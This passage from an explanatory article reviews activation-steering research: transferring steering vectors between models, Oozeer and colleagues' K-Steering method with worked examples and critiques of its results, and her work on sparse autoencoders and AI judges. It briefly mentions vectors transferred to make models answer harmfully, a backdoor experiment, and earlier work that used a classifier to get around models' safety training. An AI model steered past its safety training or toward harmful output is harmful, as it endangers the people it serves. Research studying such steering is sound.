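The vectors that worked didn't always resemble the target model's own. The "unknown" vector transferred from Qwen to Gemma pointed partly in the opposite direction to Gemma's (cosine similarity −0.36). It still raised abstention on Gemma's uncertain errors by 7 percentage points, compared with 18 for Gemma's own vector and 1 for a random one. For sentiment, most of Gemma's mean difference appears to lie along directions unrelated to the concept, so a vector can point away from the mean difference and still steer correctly.

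It is less clear how much it helps for the models to be from the same family. Related models usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, which should make mapping easier. But Chen and colleagues' vectors for Greek and Czech failed almost completely between two Gemma models, while every vector in Sadeghi and Becker's test had some effect across families. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of pair. A harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B made Qwen2 7B give harmful responses 86% or 88% of the time (the paper gives both figures), and vectors from the two Llama models reached 88% and 90%. But they fitted all these maps on the harmfulness texts, so the similar scores are little evidence of whether family matters. None of these groups ran a fair test, which would use the same general text and the same behaviours for related and unrelated models.

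### What the target's own vector leaves out

Most of these results are shares of what the target's own vector achieves, so they depend on how good that vector is. Sadeghi and Becker found that the mean difference is often not the best direction for steering sentiment. Within a single model, a direction partway between the mean difference and the best probe had 27–56% more effect for the same side effect, although the advantage shrank or disappeared when they used the same texts for probing and steering. A direction of this kind transferred from Gemma to Qwen had 120% of the effect of Qwen's own mean difference. A share above 100% means that the comparison vector was weak, and a weak comparison vector could also make a share of 70% look better than it is.

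Murphy and Brostow used a different baseline when they transferred vectors that promote particular words from one language model to another from a different family. A rotation fitted on 6,000 words kept 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. This is good evidence that a simple map is nearly as good as a more flexible one for such vectors, but the 92% doesn't measure how the transferred vectors compare with the target's own. The 96% from the backdoor experiment isn't directly comparable with any of these figures, because it covers only the prompts that the target's own activations could fix.

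## K-Steering and her other research at Martian

K-Steering steers a single model toward several attributes at once, such as an answer that is both expert and concise, whereas the transfer experiments carry one behaviour from one model to another. The method appeared in *Beyond Linear Steering*, a paper in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

### Why combined vectors weaken

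The usual way to steer is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which adds a mean difference to the model's activations. To steer toward several attributes with CAA, Oozeer and colleagues average the separate vectors. If the vector for an expert tone is (4, 0) and the one for a concise tone is (0, 4), their average is (2, 2), which pushes half as hard in each direction. Luke Marks describes the effect of CAA "washing out" as the number of tones grew in his early report, *steering language models in multiple directions*. With three tones, one often vanished.

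A larger α can make up for the averaging, but only until the text becomes incoherent. If that limit depends on the total length of the added vector, two steering vectors at right angles can each have only 1/√2, or about 71%, of the strength they could have alone. With three vectors at right angles to each other, the figure is about 58%.

Vectors that partly oppose each other lose more. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the concise and expert vectors in Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. Two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity *c* each keep a share of √((1 + *c*) / 2), which is 52% for concise and expert and 85% for casual and empathetic.

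### Following the gradient of a classifier

K-Steering replaces the fixed vectors with a classifier, a small neural network that takes one activation and gives each attribute a score, called a logit. To train it, the authors told the model to answer questions in a particular tone, saved the activation at the last token of each answer, and labelled it with that tone. They adapted the idea from Kirch and colleagues, who had similarly used a yes-or-no classifier to get around models' safety training.

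To steer, they define a loss and move the activation in the direction that lowers it:

*L*(*a*) = −(mean logit of the target attributes) + (mean logit of the attributes to avoid)

*a*′ = *a* − α∇*L*(*a*)

The gradient ∇*L* points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so a step in the opposite direction raises the target logits and lowers the avoided ones.

A toy classifier with two hidden units shows one step. The units are

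*h*₁ = ReLU(*a*₁ − *a*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*a*₁ + *a*₂)

Let the empathetic logit be *h*₂ − *h*₁ and the concise logit 2*h*₁. Steering toward empathetic and away from concise gives

*L* = −(*h*₂ − *h*₁) + 2*h*₁ = 3*h*₁ − *h*₂

At the activation (2, 1), *h*₁ is 1 and *h*₂ is 3, so both logits are 2. The gradient is 3 × (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (2, −4). With α = 0.25,

*a*′ = (2, 1) − 0.25 × (2, −4) = (1.5, 2)

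Now *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is 3.5. The empathetic logit has risen to 3.5 and the concise one has fallen to 0. A second step would go in a different direction, because the first unit is now off and the gradient has become (−1, −1). By contrast, a CAA vector is the same wherever the activation starts.

Oozeer and colleagues say that K-Steering avoids the assumption that behaviours combine linearly, but this is only partly true when it takes a single step. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so one step toward three attributes still adds the average of three vectors. The improvement is that the classifier supplies new vectors for each activation. Attributes can interact only over several steps, and the main tests use only one. Each training answer also had only one tone, so the classifier had no examples of the combinations it was meant to produce.

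The strength of K-Steering also depends on the length of the text. The method applies its update at every position and averages the loss over all of them, which Oozeer and her coauthors say lets the steering take the whole sequence into account. But the classifier scores each position separately, so the averaging only divides each position's push by the number of positions. At the same α, a token in a 500-token prompt would get a tenth of the push it would get in a 50-token prompt.

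### Removing an attribute by reflection

For removing an attribute, the authors use a different update that has no α to tune. Let *v* be the gradient of the avoided attribute's logit. Plain projection removes the part of the activation that lies along *v*:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a*·*v* / *v*·*v*)*v*

The authors subtract that part twice, which reflects the activation to the other side:

*a*′ = *a* − 2(*a*·*v* / *v*·*v*)*v*

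For *a* = (4, 2) and *v* = (1, 1), *a*·*v* is 6 and *v*·*v* is 2, so the part of *a* along *v* is (3, 3). Projection removes this part, giving (1, −1). Reflection reverses it, giving (−2, −4), and keeps the activation's length the same.

Reflection can push the model toward the attribute it was supposed to avoid. This happens when the activation already points away from *v*, as (−2, −4) does, because the same formula turns it back into (4, 2). The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

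### ToneBank, DebateMix and the search for α

Earlier multi-attribute datasets mostly combined separate yes-or-no attributes, which often can't all appear in one response. Oozeer and her coauthors therefore had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of questions. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that a model can answer in six tones: expert, empathetic, cautious, casual, concise and helpful. DebateMix has 978 debate questions for ten rhetorical styles, including appeals to precedent, analogies, moral framing and straw men.

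They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Besides CAA, they compared K-Steering with Deep Causal Transcoding (DCT), which finds steering vectors without labels. They trained 256 DCT vectors and used the one that worked best for each attribute.

For each method and combination of attributes, a binary search, typically between 0.1 and 1,024, looked for the largest α at which the model stayed coherent. At each of its 12 steps, GPT-4o-mini scored 20 responses for coherence, and the search lowered α if more than one fell below a threshold. If the search splits the range evenly, its final uncertainty is about 0.25. That is tiny compared with the α of about 50 that K-Steering used on Llama in Marks's early tests, but it is an eighth of CAA's α of about 2, so CAA may have been tuned slightly worse.

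### Results for one, two and three attributes

To measure success, Oozeer and her co-authors trained a second classifier on the model's final layer, using separate data. The table shows how much each method raised the average probability of the target attributes compared with no steering.

| Attributes | Method | DebateMix, OLMo | DebateMix, Llama | ToneBank, OLMo | ToneBank, Llama | ToneBank, Mistral |
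|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAA | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1 | DCT | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 1 | K-Steering | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 2 | CAA | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | DCT | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 3 | CAA | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 3 | DCT | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
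| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

K-Steering beat both baselines in 13 of 15 comparisons, twice by 0.01. It tied with DCT once and lost to CAA once, on Mistral with two tones (0.09 against 0.12). The K-Steering paper reports the tie as the only exception, and the published version contains the same error. K-Steering's DebateMix scores are also identical for OLMo and Llama in all three rows, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

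The gains shrink as attributes are added, but much of the decline is probably due to how they are measured. As described in the paper, the classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so the average over three targets can't exceed 0.33. With six tones, the unsteered average over all combinations is 1/6, so the largest possible gains are 0.83 for one tone, 0.33 for two and 0.17 for three. K-Steering's gain of 0.07 to 0.09 with three tones is about half the maximum.

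K-Steering's lead over CAA, measured the same way and averaged over the five columns, was about 28% of the possible gain for one attribute, 16% for two and 24% for three. The lead was no larger for combinations than for single attributes, which suggests that K-Steering was better at steering toward attributes in general, rather than mainly at combining them. In a separate test of single attributes on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, it also scored higher than CAA for bias, refusal, toxicity and unhelpfulness.

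All these scores come from a second classifier with the same design as the one K-Steering changes activations to satisfy. This is a weakness because an activation could satisfy both classifiers without much change in the text. The transfer experiments also showed that the direction that best detects a concept isn't always the one that best steers it.

Oozeer and her coauthors therefore had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses themselves. For each model, dataset and number of attributes, they chose the combination where the classifier measured the largest gap between K-Steering and CAA. The judge agreed with the classifier in 10 of 15 cases and picked CAA in the other five. Random guessing would match the classifier at least that often about 15% of the time, and these were the cases where the difference should have been easiest to notice. With three attributes, the setting that most needs a better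 method, the judge picked CAA in three of five cases.

### More layers, more steps and removal

Oozeer and her coauthors also steered Llama at every layer at once, toward one debate style and away from another. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1 for how often and how strongly the style changed. Across six pairs of styles, K-Steering and CAA each won two and tied two. K-Steering averaged 0.75 and CAA averaged 0.78, and the paper acknowledges that there was no clear winner.

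Taking several small steps generally helped, and six to eight of them could match one larger step. With a large α, extra steps quickly made the text incoherent. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the classifier, which according to the paper takes several orders of magnitude more computation than adding a CAA vector. This is still little computation compared with running the language model, because the classifier has fewer than a million weights and the smallest language model steered has three billion.

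Removal by reflection beat the CAA version, which projects out the mean difference, on 6 of 10 debate styles. It didn't win on any tone. It tied on empathetic and lost narrowly on most others, but on expert it scored 0.43 against CAA's 0.70.

Oozeer and her coauthors also checked for side effects on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With K-Steering, average accuracy matched the unsteered model's to three decimal places, for both models and any number of tones. CAA lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. K-Steering may have few side effects, but it may also have barely acted on these prompts. Each prompt included three worked examples, and averaging over so many token positions would have made the change at each one very small.

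### Tests by other groups

Ghasemi and colleagues tested K-Steering on five of ToneBank's tones as a baseline for their own method, which rotates activations instead of adding to them. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of each tone out of 10. K-Steering scored below CAA on all three models, whether the target was one, two or three tones. On Llama 3.2 3B, which Oozeer's team had also used, K-Steering scored 4.59 for one tone, against 5.75 for CAA and 3.80 without steering. For two tones, it scored 4.91, slightly below the unsteered model's 5.06. Across the three models, it scored lower than no steering in five of the six tests with more than one tone.

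Ghasemi's team had an incentive to show that their own method was best, but no obvious reason to favour one baseline over the other. They may not have tuned K-Steering well on Qwen 2.5 7B, where it didn't change the tone scores or coherence much. The search for α is supposed to continue until coherence suffers, so it may have stopped too early. Stopping early doesn't explain the results for the two Llama models, where coherence did fall and the tones still came through less strongly than with CAA.

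K-Steering also failed a test in *Policy Gradient Steering* by Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), but that test is less informative about language models. The task was to make a small navigation network prefer one of two routes. K-Steering raised the chance of the upper route from 43% to 45%, and CAA did no better. At the fork, the network's activation is the same whichever route it then takes, so a method that learns from differences between activations has no difference to learn from there.

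The broader idea that steering shouldn't always follow a straight line has better support. Two of Oozeer's co-authors, Abdullah and Barez, worked on *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), which moves activations along curves fitted to the data. It consistently beat a linear method on two small models, in tests that steered one attribute at a time. Raval's team also report that activation space is curved, because distances along it differ from straight-line distances. That evidence is weaker, because they measure the two distances in different coordinates. Even a flat space would give a ratio of 3 between the two distances if the map between the coordinates stretched everything threefold.

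### Her other papers

Oozeer has also worked on sparse autoencoders. BatchTopK, a common type, keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of tokens. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, call this an "activation lottery" because rare but strong features can crowd out moderate ones that appear more consistently. Their Sampled-SAE first scores each feature over the whole batch, then selects activations only from the top-scoring features. On a small model, Pythia-160M, the best versions were better for detecting known concepts and had less "absorption", in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one, but they were worse at reconstructing the original activations. Synthetic data with known features could have tested the lottery explanation directly, but there BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance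 and Sampled-SAE did much worse. The team was still looking for the cause.

Their explanation of the scoring also contains an error. They say that their main score, the square root of the sum of a feature's squared strengths, ranks a feature with strength 10 on half of the tokens above one with strength 100 on 5% of them. Per 100 tokens, the sums are 50 × 10² = 5,000 and 5 × 100² = 50,000, so the rarer feature scores higher. The gains may be real, but this explanation of how the score produces them is wrong.

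With the Apart researchers, Oozeer worked on combining the scores of several AI judges. Sprejer and colleagues had ten language-model judges rate 2,000 answers, each for a different quality such as truthfulness or clarity, and trained a small network to predict an overall preference from the ten scores. The network explained 57.8% of the variation in preferences, compared with 49.8% for a plain mean and 54.4% for linear regression. Linear regression alone therefore achieved more than half of the improvement over the mean. The preferences came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a CEO, so they may differ from those of real people.

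Judges like these are central to "expert orchestration", which Quirke and colleagues propose in *Beyond Monoliths*. They argue that specialist models are easier to evaluate and repair than one model that does everything, because each has a narrower job and fixing one doesn't affect the others. They also warn that vector steering has "whack-a-mole" side effects, which is in some tension with Oozeer's steering research. The two are compatible if steering works better on specialists, which Quirke and colleagues agree will also need repairs. Much of their case rests on analogies with markets, juries and multicellular life. The jury analogy depends on the judges making independent mistakes, but Sprejer and colleagues warn that AI judges may make the same ones.

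In a 2026 paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Lan, Oozeer and five co-authors called for a better way to check interpretability research. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and corrections at any time, and where the community would turn good practice into guidelines. Software would track which evidence each claim depends on and warn readers when any of that evidence fails.

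They apply this to steering too, arguing that anyone who says a model "steers well" should define what that means and test it on varied benchmarks. The platform doesn't exist yet, and they acknowledge that it would need many active users. K-Steering would be a good early case for it, since the published results table contains an error and the strongest evidence against the method is in a paper about a competing one.
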